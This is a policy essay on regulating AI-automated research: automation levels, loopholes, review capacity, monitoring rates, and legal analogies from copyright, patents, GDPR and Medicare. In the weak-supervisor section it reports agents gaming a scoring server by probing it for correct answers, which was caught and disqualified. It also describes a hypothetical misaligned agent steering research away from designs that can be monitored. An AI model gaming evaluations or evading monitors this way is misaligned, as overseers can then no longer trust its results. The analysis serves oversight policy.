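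A company's incentives would also change once a level had legal consequences. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of METR's study. A company seeking investors may be glad to report that AI leads a quarter of its research. If work at level 4 needed a licence, the same company would have a reason to classify much of it as level 3.

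### Where a law could draw the line

Road law already uses a similar scale. SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and California applies its rules on autonomous vehicles to levels 3 and above. At SAE's level 2 the driver must watch the road at all times, and from level 3 the car does so under set conditions. The manufacturer assigns this duty in advance, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 even if the driver falls asleep. Epoch AI's levels instead describe what people did, so the same agents in the same lab could work at level 3 one day and at level 5 the next, when the researcher is ill and nobody checks.

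A ban on research at level 5 would not have restricted any of the work that Anthropic measured in August. METR similarly found, according to Globaia's summary, that AI cannot yet contribute anything highly significant to the core of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life". Such a ban could still be worth having, since legislatures work slowly and the share at level 4 rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

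A lab could stay below level 5 with very little human work. If a lab had 300 projects that agents run from start to finish, it could hire one person to approve the results and allow ninety seconds for each, which would take seven and a half hours in total. The lab's lawyers would grade all 300 projects at level 4 because a human approves the outputs. A prosecutor would answer that ninety seconds is "little" involvement and the projects are still at level 5. The rubric cannot settle the argument because Epoch AI never set a minimum for human involvement, though a forecaster doesn't need one.

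A law that drew a line between levels 3 and 4 would have covered about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, but under 1% in February. It would probably also have covered some work that a legislature wants to encourage. For example, Anthropic's safety study of weak supervisors, in which agents designed every experiment, looks like level 4.

The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on the difference between "close human direction" and a human who "supervises", but both phrases describe a person who makes decisions and sometimes changes what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues suggest separating them by the granular decisions on the way to a goal, which people plausibly no longer have to make at level 4. The text filter involves dozens of these decisions, such as how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates, how short a page may be, and whether computer code should follow the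 same rules as prose. At level 3 the researcher makes the decisions that matter, while at level 4 the agents make all of them, and the researcher may notice afterwards that the filter has removed most of the Welsh text.

Grading projects by who made the granular decisions would be clearer than grading them by whether a human directed the work closely. But a lab could get around this rule by having its agents stop at each choice and offer the researcher three options, with the recommended one at the top. If the researcher always took the recommendation, the log would contain dozens of human decisions and the project would look like level 3, even though the researcher had contributed about as much as someone with ninety seconds per project.

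The level also depends on how a lab divides up its work. In the conscientious researcher's project, the design of the experiments was at level 3 and the code at level 4. If the lab listed both as one task called "develop the filter", it could argue for level 3, and the figures would no longer show that AI led the coding. A statute would therefore have to specify the list of tasks. Epoch AI's list is the obvious candidate, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and what to put into the main model, and leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

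A fixed list would also become outdated. Epoch AI concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. For example, its list includes writing a memo that summarizes the key results, but agents that share results in other ways might never write one. A regulator who kept grading memo-writing would then learn nothing about how those agents worked.

### A closed loop behind a low average

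Anthropic published its automation levels as shares of all its AI R&D. Pistillo and colleagues object that such shares can hide a closed loop, in which AI leads every step of one line of research while people work on other things.

Three imaginary labs show how. Each has ten lines of research with the same six steps as the text-filter project, or sixty steps in total. In Lab A, people do much of the work in nine lines, which have levels of 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Agents lead every step of the tenth line, at level 4. In Lab B, agents write the code in every line, so all ten have levels of 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Lab C's lines have the same levels as Lab A's first nine, except that agents lead one step in six of the ten lines, a different step in each.

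| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Steps that AI leads | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| AI-led share of each kind of step | 10% of every kind | All of the coding, none of the rest | 10% of every kind |
| Lines of research that AI leads throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The labs' averages are identical. Lab B looks the most automated by the share of steps that AI leads, although a person directs five of the six steps in each of its lines of research. Only Lab A has a closed loop. If its tenth line were the text-filter project, agents could find a saving, test it and put it into the recipe for the next model, and the lab would still report that AI led only a tenth of its research.

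Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs report the automation level for each category of task, using a standard list, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is needed because Lab A and Lab C have matching figures in every category, so a regulator who saw only those figures could not tell the two labs apart.

Lab A could avoid the flag by having a person choose the tenth line's next question from a short list. That might take the step out of level 4, but it would change little else. A regulator might therefore want to know about any line in which AI leads five of the six steps. The lab could also avoid the flag by merging the tenth line with a neighbouring one that people direct, so someone other than the lab would have to decide where one line ends and the next begins.

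The AI-led share also depends on how steps are weighted. The table counts every step equally, which puts the share at 10%. If the tenth line used half of Lab A's computing power, weighting by computing power would raise the share to 50%. Anyone who sets a percentage limit therefore has to specify what it is a percentage of.

### California's recommendation

California may soon make reporting some of these figures mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, and the state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November. Pistillo and colleagues report that the agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, similar to what Anthropic does voluntarily. The press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the recommendation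 more broadly as transparency into automated AI R&D and recursive self-improvement. The agency also wants the state to be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

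An imprecise scale is good enough for a reporting duty, but not for a legal limit on AI-led work. An official who learns that AI-led work has grown from 1% to 26% in six months knows that something important is happening, even if another rater would have said 21% or 39%. If the limit were 30%, however, whether a lab at 26% complied with the law would depend on who did the grading.

The press release's definition creates another problem for the cap, because it describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". A researcher's opening request is an input, so Lab A could argue that its closed loop falls outside the definition. A reporting duty modelled on Anthropic's index would not expose the loop either, because the index gives only company-wide shares, so the legislature would have to ask for the flag as well.

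California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws that could supply graders other than the labs. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

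## Planning: who decides what is investigated

An automation level rolls several kinds of human involvement into one grade. A drafter could test them separately instead, beginning with planning. The outcome of that test depends on which decision counts as the plan, because even a small project has at least four layers of planning. In the text-filter project they are:

- Setting the goal. Someone wants the next model to cost less to train.
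- Choosing the question. Someone decides to look into trimming the training text.
- Designing the experiment. Someone picks the filters, the test models and the acceptable loss of quality.
- Choosing the next step. The first filter saves money but makes the model worse at arithmetic. Someone decides whether to loosen it, to exempt pages with numbers on them, or to give up.

If a statute required a person to "plan" the research without saying which layer of planning it meant, making any one of these decisions might be enough. Setting the goal takes the least effort. A manager could type "Make our next training run cheaper" on Monday, and agents could choose the question, design the experiments and respond to every result until Friday. The lab's lawyers would argue that the manager's sentence was the human plan. Even one sentence a year, such as "Find ways to improve our models," might satisfy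 the statute.

The term "direction-setting" is used inconsistently. Pistillo and colleagues use it to mean deciding both which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Anthropic uses it more narrowly. It wrote of its April 2026 project on weak supervisors, "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", although the agents had designed every experiment. A lab and a regulator could therefore both accept a rule that reserves direction-setting for humans but disagree about whether that project broke it.

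### What people planned in the weak-supervisor project

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes who did what in a project where agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. A weak model represented people who have to supervise an AI system smarter than themselves, and a strong model learned from the weak model's often mistaken answers.

The comparison was uneven. The two people spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, while the agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had five days and could invent new ones. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. But an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, including computing, so a lab has little reason to care whether the comparison was fair.

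People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rules, and gave each agent a deliberately vague starting point. For example, they pointed one agent towards tools for examining a model's inner workings and another towards giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

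Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, that the agents did worse with more detailed plans, whether they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing or started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had drawn up in advance. Both findings come from development logs, and the researchers did not confirm them at full scale. If they hold, a lab gets its best results by giving each agent about one vague sentence of direction. A rule that required only a human goal would permit this, while one that required human-designed experiments would forbid it. A regulator who wants to slow research might accept the lost performance.

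A short instruction also leaves room for agents to work on something other than what people planned. In one task from a study of supervision, the strong model had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and told the model to choose it and ignore its teacher. Other agents spent part of their time studying the scoring server, and extracted correct answers from it by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

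The headline score also did not carry over to every setting. The best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. The problem Anthropic picked was unusually easy to automate because it has a single objective score. People may have to do more of the planning for problems without one.

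A later project came closer to what the proposed bans are meant to cover. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct failures such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. People chose the benchmarks and the constraints. Claude tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If the law had required a person to choose each step, someone would have had to make a decision at least every 72 minutes on average, day and night. The project was safety research, which most legislators would prefer not to slow down.

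### Choosing the next step

Anthropic describes the daily work of research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, and it has tested whether its models make these decisions better than its staff do. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken the session off course, though it later recovered. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

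Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so these figures do not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

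The two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose every research decision resembles one set of moments or the other, and let *p* be the share that resembles the first, in which the researcher went wrong. The model would win overall if 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) exceeded 0.5, which requires *p* to be above about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong in more than two-thirds of decisions, a surprisingly high share. Anthropic does not report how often they do.

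The judge adds some uncertainty because it is a Claude model assessing suggestions from other Claude models, and because it compares an untried step with one that somebody took. The comparison between models is more reliable because each was tested on the same 129 moments. The later model did better.

The fourth layer becomes harder to use in law as AI suggestions improve. Researchers will usually, and rightly, accept a good suggestion for the next step, so a log of human decisions would again be weak evidence of whose ideas they were. Forbidding them to accept suggestions would defeat the purpose of a good assistant, which is useful because it sometimes suggests something better than the researcher had in mind.

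### How copyright and patent offices grade human contribution

Officials in two other fields already have to decide whether a person contributed enough to something a machine helped make. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of what an AI system produces from them.

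The Office illustrated the point by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand to hold the paper. In the Office's view, a better prompt would not have made the user an author. The Office likened repeatedly revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice and gave no weight to the hours spent on it. It also gave no weight to picking the best result, which it compared to curating a "living garden".

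By the Copyright Office's standard, the manager who asked for cheaper training planned nothing, and neither did a researcher who picked one idea from an agent's list of ten. But copyright protects how a work expresses an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office denies protection to most prompts because it treats them as ideas. In research the idea is often the most important part, so a person could fail the copyright test and still have done the planning that a legislator cares about.

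Patent law is a closer match because it does protect ideas, if they are specific enough. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), requires an inventor to be a human who conceived the invention. Conception means having a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan". The solution must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research.

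The patent test distinguishes a general goal, such as cheaper training, from a research plan, such as trimming the text, and from a specific solution. Only a person who worked out which text to drop, and by what rule, would have conceived the filter. If agents worked that out, the filter would quite possibly have no inventor. A research law could adopt this standard by requiring a person to have a specific solution in mind before the agents start. But people run many experiments because nobody knows the solution yet, so the rule would prohibit a good deal of ordinary research that people do without AI.

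The USPTO's guidance also does not resolve the hardest case, which is telling someone who conceived a solution from someone who read it in an agent's report and understood it. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and accepts that they may "generate ideas" for a human who conceived the invention. A person shows conception by describing the invention in detail, but a careful reader of the report could do that too.

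In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance with a test that graded the size of the human contribution to an invention. The test used criteria that courts had developed for disputes between co-inventors, including whether a person contributed significantly to the conception. The office withdrew the guidance after 21 months because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, which leaves nobody to weigh the human's share against. The criteria now apply only when several people worked on an invention. A research law would not face this legal obstacle, because it could require officials to compare the person's part with the machine's.

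The USPTO and the Copyright Office both depend heavily on what applicants tell them. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and its guidance tells examiners to reject applications that name an AI system as an inventor. An applicant who leaves the AI off the form is therefore unlikely to face questions at that stage. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount, and to describe briefly what the human contributed. It has registered hundreds of works on this basis, protecting only the human part. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, protection covers the text and the arrangement but not the pictures, which the author made with the image generator Midjourney. The Office had originally registered the whole book, and it reopened the case after learning about Midjourney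 from the author's social media posts.

Relying on applicants works fairly well in these fields because somebody else has a reason to investigate later. A company accused of infringing a patent can try to prove in court that the named inventor invented nothing. When a lab declares that a person planned an internal experiment, no competitor has the same incentive or access to check. Nobody would challenge the lab's account unless an inspector or a whistleblower did. A lab also has more to gain from exaggerating, because it could keep an entire research programme running, while a copyright applicant gains only a right over one work.

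### People can understand research they did not plan

A mathematical result from November 2026 shows that the people who understand a piece of research need not have planned it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a decades-old open problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds it without using randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, drew attention to their disclosure that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

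They might not count as the inventors of their own algorithm under the patent test. But they would easily pass a test of understanding, because they simplified a difficult proof, which requires understanding it.

Other papers from the same month divide the work differently. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), another paper on spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a proof that part of the problem is hard. The researchers simplified both, checked them and took full responsibility. In *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), the researchers had their own proof and suggested where to extend it, and Astra 6 worked out details and found useful connections to earlier results. In *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the target by suggesting that a stronger theorem was true. It also offered a way to prove it, but the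 researchers then built a proof with a substantially different structure. Classifying research only by whether a human planned it would reduce all four papers to a yes or a no, based on little except the researchers' own descriptions.

Mathematics is an easy case because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. To check the claim that a text filter saves a fifth of the cost, a reader would have to repeat the training runs. Still, Wen and colleagues found it much quicker to understand and verify their agents' methods than to think of them themselves. They expect checking to become harder, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

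The best reason to keep the planning test, even if people can understand research they did not plan, is that planning also determines what nobody investigates. Pistillo and colleagues describe an agent with the wrong goals that steers a company towards model designs that are hard to monitor, or spends the safety budget on experiments that lead nowhere. Each result could be sound, and a researcher could verify them all without noticing what the agent had avoided. Similarly, checking the spanning-tree proof does not show what other problems the AI might have solved. This supports having humans choose the goals and questions, the first two layers, much more than it supports a rule about who designs each experiment.

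### Counting what agents may spend without asking

An inspector can see who had permission to act on an idea, though not who came up with it. Pistillo and colleagues, citing work by the research organization RAND, propose tracking the resources that agents may use for their own research without human approval. These include the computing power agents can allocate to experiments and their access to training runs and to the tests that labs use to evaluate models.

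They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that can design new kinds of model. The first can make many decisions on its own and still affect little beyond the speed of the software. The second could shape how a lab trains and tests its next model. On this view, an agent's freedom to plan is most dangerous when the agent also has the means to carry out its plans. Computing power is an especially important means because experiments use so much of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading researchers that a lab employing "all the most brilliant people in the world" would probably progress more slowly than labs do today with a hundredth of the computing power.

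A lab might let agents use up to 1,000 chip-hours on a project and require them to ask a person for more. An inspector could check this by comparing the permission settings with the usage logs, without having to work out what anyone was thinking. Unlike a cap on all research computing, this limit would let people use as much computing as they liked on experiments they had chosen.

The limit would have to apply to groups of agents as well as to individual agents. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform could use ten chip-hours a day without asking, together they could use 300,000 a day. Pistillo and colleagues count the resources of any group of agents that can coordinate. A lab could still divide one project into several smaller ones, each just below the limit, so an inspector would need to see which projects shared results.

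A spending limit would also miss cheap discoveries. The weak-supervisor project cost about $18,000, and the method that Claude found for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,000 training examples. Neither would stand out in a leading lab's spending. The limit is more useful when a lab tests whether a cheap discovery works on a large model. The weak-supervisor method looked excellent on small models but failed on a production one, and agents could not have learned this without much larger resources. If they had to ask for those resources, a person could refuse before a promising idea became part of a production model.

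How much a spending limit constrains agents depends on how their requests for more are handled. If a manager grants every request within a minute, the agents effectively have no limit, even though the logs will show that they never exceeded their allowance.

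## Approval: what a sign-off has to involve

A rule that requires human approval has the same weakness as a spending limit. Its drafter has to specify what the person approves and what they must do before approving it, because agents now produce far more work than the people working with them can read.

### Actions, changes, experiments and large decisions

In the text-filter project, a researcher could approve every command the agents run, every change to the shared code, every experiment, or only the decision to train the next large model on the filtered text.

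Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, so a researcher who keeps that setting has to approve opening a file, then editing it, then running it. Many people tire of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how the company's customers use agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action.

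Approving each action works well for stopping a single harmful act, such as deleting a dataset or contacting an outside server, but it is a poor way to catch bad research, since every command could be harmless while the filter threw out most of the Welsh text. It also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among developers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though a Claude model did the classifying and the sample did not come from a lab's own research.

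A code change is a set of edits that are merged into the shared codebase together. Reviewing it can catch bugs, planted back doors and unintended settings. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, so the engineer had one question to answer instead of hundreds.

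A proper sign-off requires reading the code. After studying 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised in 2006 that reviewers read no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, the practitioner whose agents write up to 20,000 lines a week would need up to 40 hours to read them, a full working week. Anthropic regards its own review backlog as a clear example of Amdahl's law, that speeding up one part of a process reveals the next slowest part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing once took 80% of the time for each change and review took 20%, agents that write instantly could make the process at most five times faster, unless the lab also cut back on review.

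Approving an experiment means agreeing, before it runs, to the question, the method, the computing budget and the result that would count as success. These fit on a page, and a researcher might need 20 minutes to consider them. At that rate, the more than 220 experiments that three agents ran in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* would have taken at least 73 hours to approve. Such approval can stop a dangerous or badly designed test, and it prevents agents from choosing the measure of success after they have seen the results.

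Approving each experiment also lets the researcher know how many attempts there were. Suppose agents test 50 useless filters, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A researcher who approved all 50 experiments would know to distrust a single winner, but one who saw only the winning filter would not. Neither would have read the code, though, and it might not do what the page described.

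The largest decisions include starting a costly training run, letting staff and agents use a new model inside the company, and loosening the monitoring of agents. Several senior people may need days to read and argue about each one. They can notice problems that can't be seen in any single change, for instance that a model has become much better at hacking since the last review, but they are unlikely to find an error in any one of the thousands of changes behind the decision.

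### The arithmetic of attention

Let *k* be the number of agent workdays per human workday, and *f* the time needed to check a piece of work as a fraction of the time the agents spent on it. Checking fills the reviewer's day when *k* × *f* = 1. In OpenAI's October figures, published in November 2026, *k* was 5.7, so the day is full when *f* is 1/5.7, or about 18%.

The ratio of agent hours to research staff hours has risen quickly. OpenAI reports that its agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June 2026. The table shows how much time a researcher could spend on each eight hours of agent work as the ratio grows.

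| Agent workdays per human workday | Largest *f* | Checking time per agent workday, if the researcher does nothing else | The same, if checking takes a quarter of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about June 2026) | 100% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | 32% | 155 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 5.7 (October 2026) | 18% | 84 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 5% | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 1% | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

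An average doesn't show how much the heaviest users rely on agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in June, when the research organization as a whole was near a ratio of 1, the top 1% of daily users across the company were already running more than 60 hours of agent work a day. For someone who works eight hours a day, that is a ratio of more than 7.5.

Reviewers fall behind before their day is full, because work does not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random and reviews vary in length. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, items wait on average *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review length. If reviews average half an hour, the average wait is half an hour when the reviewer is busy half the time, four and a half hours at 90%, and nine and a half hours at 95%.

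Agents that need a sign-off sit idle until they get it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A lab that wants to use those hours can hire more reviewers (the most expensive option), ask reviewers to spend less time on each item, or require fewer approvals.

The arithmetic overstates the problem in one respect, because *k* measures how long agents run, not what they produce. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds a workday to the ratio but may produce only one line in a log. Researchers also discard much of what agents make. If only a tenth of the work feeds into something the lab adopts, a researcher who spends a quarter of the day checking would have three and a half hours for each agent workday that contributes. But a reviewer who ignores the discarded work will not know that the winning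 filter was one of 50.

The fraction *f* also varies widely between fields. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through the text the agents generated. Nobody had to read it, because a computer checked the proof. Without a computer check, errors can survive until after publication. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts on 7 October, the day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A text filter is even harder to check, because that requires repeating training runs.

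All these figures are upper limits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a company with enough reviewers may still decide that reviewing costs too much. The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a researcher who has 84 minutes available but clicks "accept" after ten seconds has not exercised oversight.

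### How much agent activity people review

The review rates that labs have disclosed are far below these ceilings, but they concern safety monitoring, not research quality. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents on the platform produce 50 million to 100 million a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions go to a person for review. Pistillo and colleagues put the overall share that people review at under 0.01%.

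The monitors look for misconduct, such as an agent trying to get round its restrictions. An agent that honestly chose a bad threshold for the text filter would be unlikely to set one off. The figures also leave out researchers who routinely read their own agents' results, so 0.01% is not the share of AI research that people review. To estimate that share, a lab would have to record how often researchers examined the code, data and results they relied on.

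Monitoring of this kind also happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot serve as approval. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A burst of flags could cause much longer delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years, though a lab would presumably assign more reviewers.

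### Europe's test of meaningful involvement

Lawmakers in other fields have had to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let the person ask for a human to intervene.

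Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by leaving every decision to its software and paying one employee to press a button at the end. European regulators addressed this in guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which says that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

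A researcher who approves all six steps of the text-filter project without opening a file would fail this test. The researcher has the authority to refuse and probably the competence to judge, but has not considered any of the data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had cut drivers off from its app after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic. Their involvement alone was not enough, because Uber had not shown what relevant qualifications or knowledge they had.

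In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank would not be able to.

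The same reasoning would let a regulator look past a manager's signature to the recommendation behind it. If agents write a memo in favour of the text filter, and the manager accepts nearly every such memo, the memo is arguably the decision. This would close a loophole, but it might also catch a manager who accepts most memos because most of them are right. Unlike a loan officer who receives only a single number, a manager can examine the experiment behind a memo. A rule for research should therefore depend on whether the manager examined the evidence, and a high rate of agreement should lead the regulator to look more closely.

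Article 22 also has people with good reasons to enforce it in court, such as the woman who lost the loan and the drivers who lost their work. A research law that borrowed the European test would need an inspector to bring the cases, as a planning test would.

### Medicare's rule for anaesthesia

American regulators defined real supervision more concretely by listing what a supervisor must do. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays physicians to direct anaesthetics that someone else gives, often a nurse anaesthetist. To earn the payment, the physician must do seven things for each patient:

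1. Examine and evaluate the patient beforehand.
2. Prescribe the anaesthesia plan.
3. Personally take part in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction (putting the patient to sleep) and emergence (waking the patient), where these apply.
4. Make sure that a qualified person carries out any part the physician does not.
5. Monitor the anaesthetic at frequent intervals.
6. Remain physically present and available to treat emergencies.
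7. Provide whatever care the patient needs afterwards.

A physician may direct no more than four cases at once, and may not take on other work that interferes with these duties. The physician must also record in the patient's notes the examination, the aftercare and their presence at the demanding moments. Medicare pays less if a physician directs a fifth case, but doing so is not a crime.

An auditor can check the seven conditions without knowing what the physician was thinking, for example by asking whether the physician was in the room at induction and counting how many operations overlapped. A similar rule for research might require a named researcher to examine the question before agents start, set the plan, take part when agents choose the measure of success and when they interpret the results, check on long runs, and do all this for only a few projects at a time. The inattentive researcher's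 six clicks would meet none of these requirements.

The limit of four would have to be adapted for AI research. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had four or more agents running at once at their average daily peak, so a cap of four agents each would affect most of them, or close to it. One project may also use a hundred agents, and a lead agent can start others without asking, so a cap on agents would be either severe or easy to misreport. A cap on projects would fit the medical rule better, but people would disagree about where one project ends.

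Research on anaesthesia suggests that such a cap can be too high. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics* (Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from one large hospital to work out how often the critical parts of operations would coincide and leave no supervising physician free. If each physician covered two operating rooms, at least one such lapse would have occurred on 35% of days. With three rooms, lapses would have occurred on nearly every day. Most would have come before 8 a.m., because the day's first operations start at about the same time. A physician can therefore stay within the legal limit of four and still be unable to attend every moment that the rule requires.

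Patients may also do worse when each anesthesiologist covers more operations at once. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, compared about 579,000 patients at 23 American hospitals. After adjustment for risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication when the anesthesiologist covered between one and two operations on average, compared with 5.75% when the anesthesiologist covered between three and four, or about one more for every 145 patients. The ratios weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. But the risk seems to rise gradually within the legal limit, which suggests that supervision doesn't suddenly stop working at a particular ratio.

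Overlaps should matter less in research because an experiment, unlike a patient, can wait for its supervisor. A law could require agents to stop at each demanding moment until the researcher arrives, although this would leave some agents idle. But demanding moments are harder to identify in research. Every anaesthetist knows that induction is dangerous. In the text-filter project, the most important decision might have been the minimum page length, and the researchers might learn this only after training a large model.

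### Decisions that only people may make

Another approach is to reserve a short list of decisions for people and examine those properly. These are called non-delegable decisions. Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs disclose which ones they reserve, and suggest that a government body could draw up a standard list. Their examples include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up an experiment;
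- deploying a model inside the company or outside it;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- choosing which version of a model to develop further;
- pausing or continuing development after a risk assessment;
- retiring or replacing a model.

They also want labs to explain how they ensure that the people approving these decisions use their own judgement, and to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The leading labs have not gone this far. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but this describes current practice and does not commit the company to keeping it.

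The main advantage of a short list is that people have time to consider each decision. Suppose a lab makes 40 reserved decisions a year, and three senior people spend two working days on each. That comes to 240 person-days, or about one employee's working year. By comparison, a lab with 1,000 researchers and OpenAI's ratio would have 5,700 agent workdays to check every day. In two days, the approvers can read the evidence, ask for another experiment and hear from colleagues who disagree. They may still lean towards whatever an agent recommends, even though they have time to question it.

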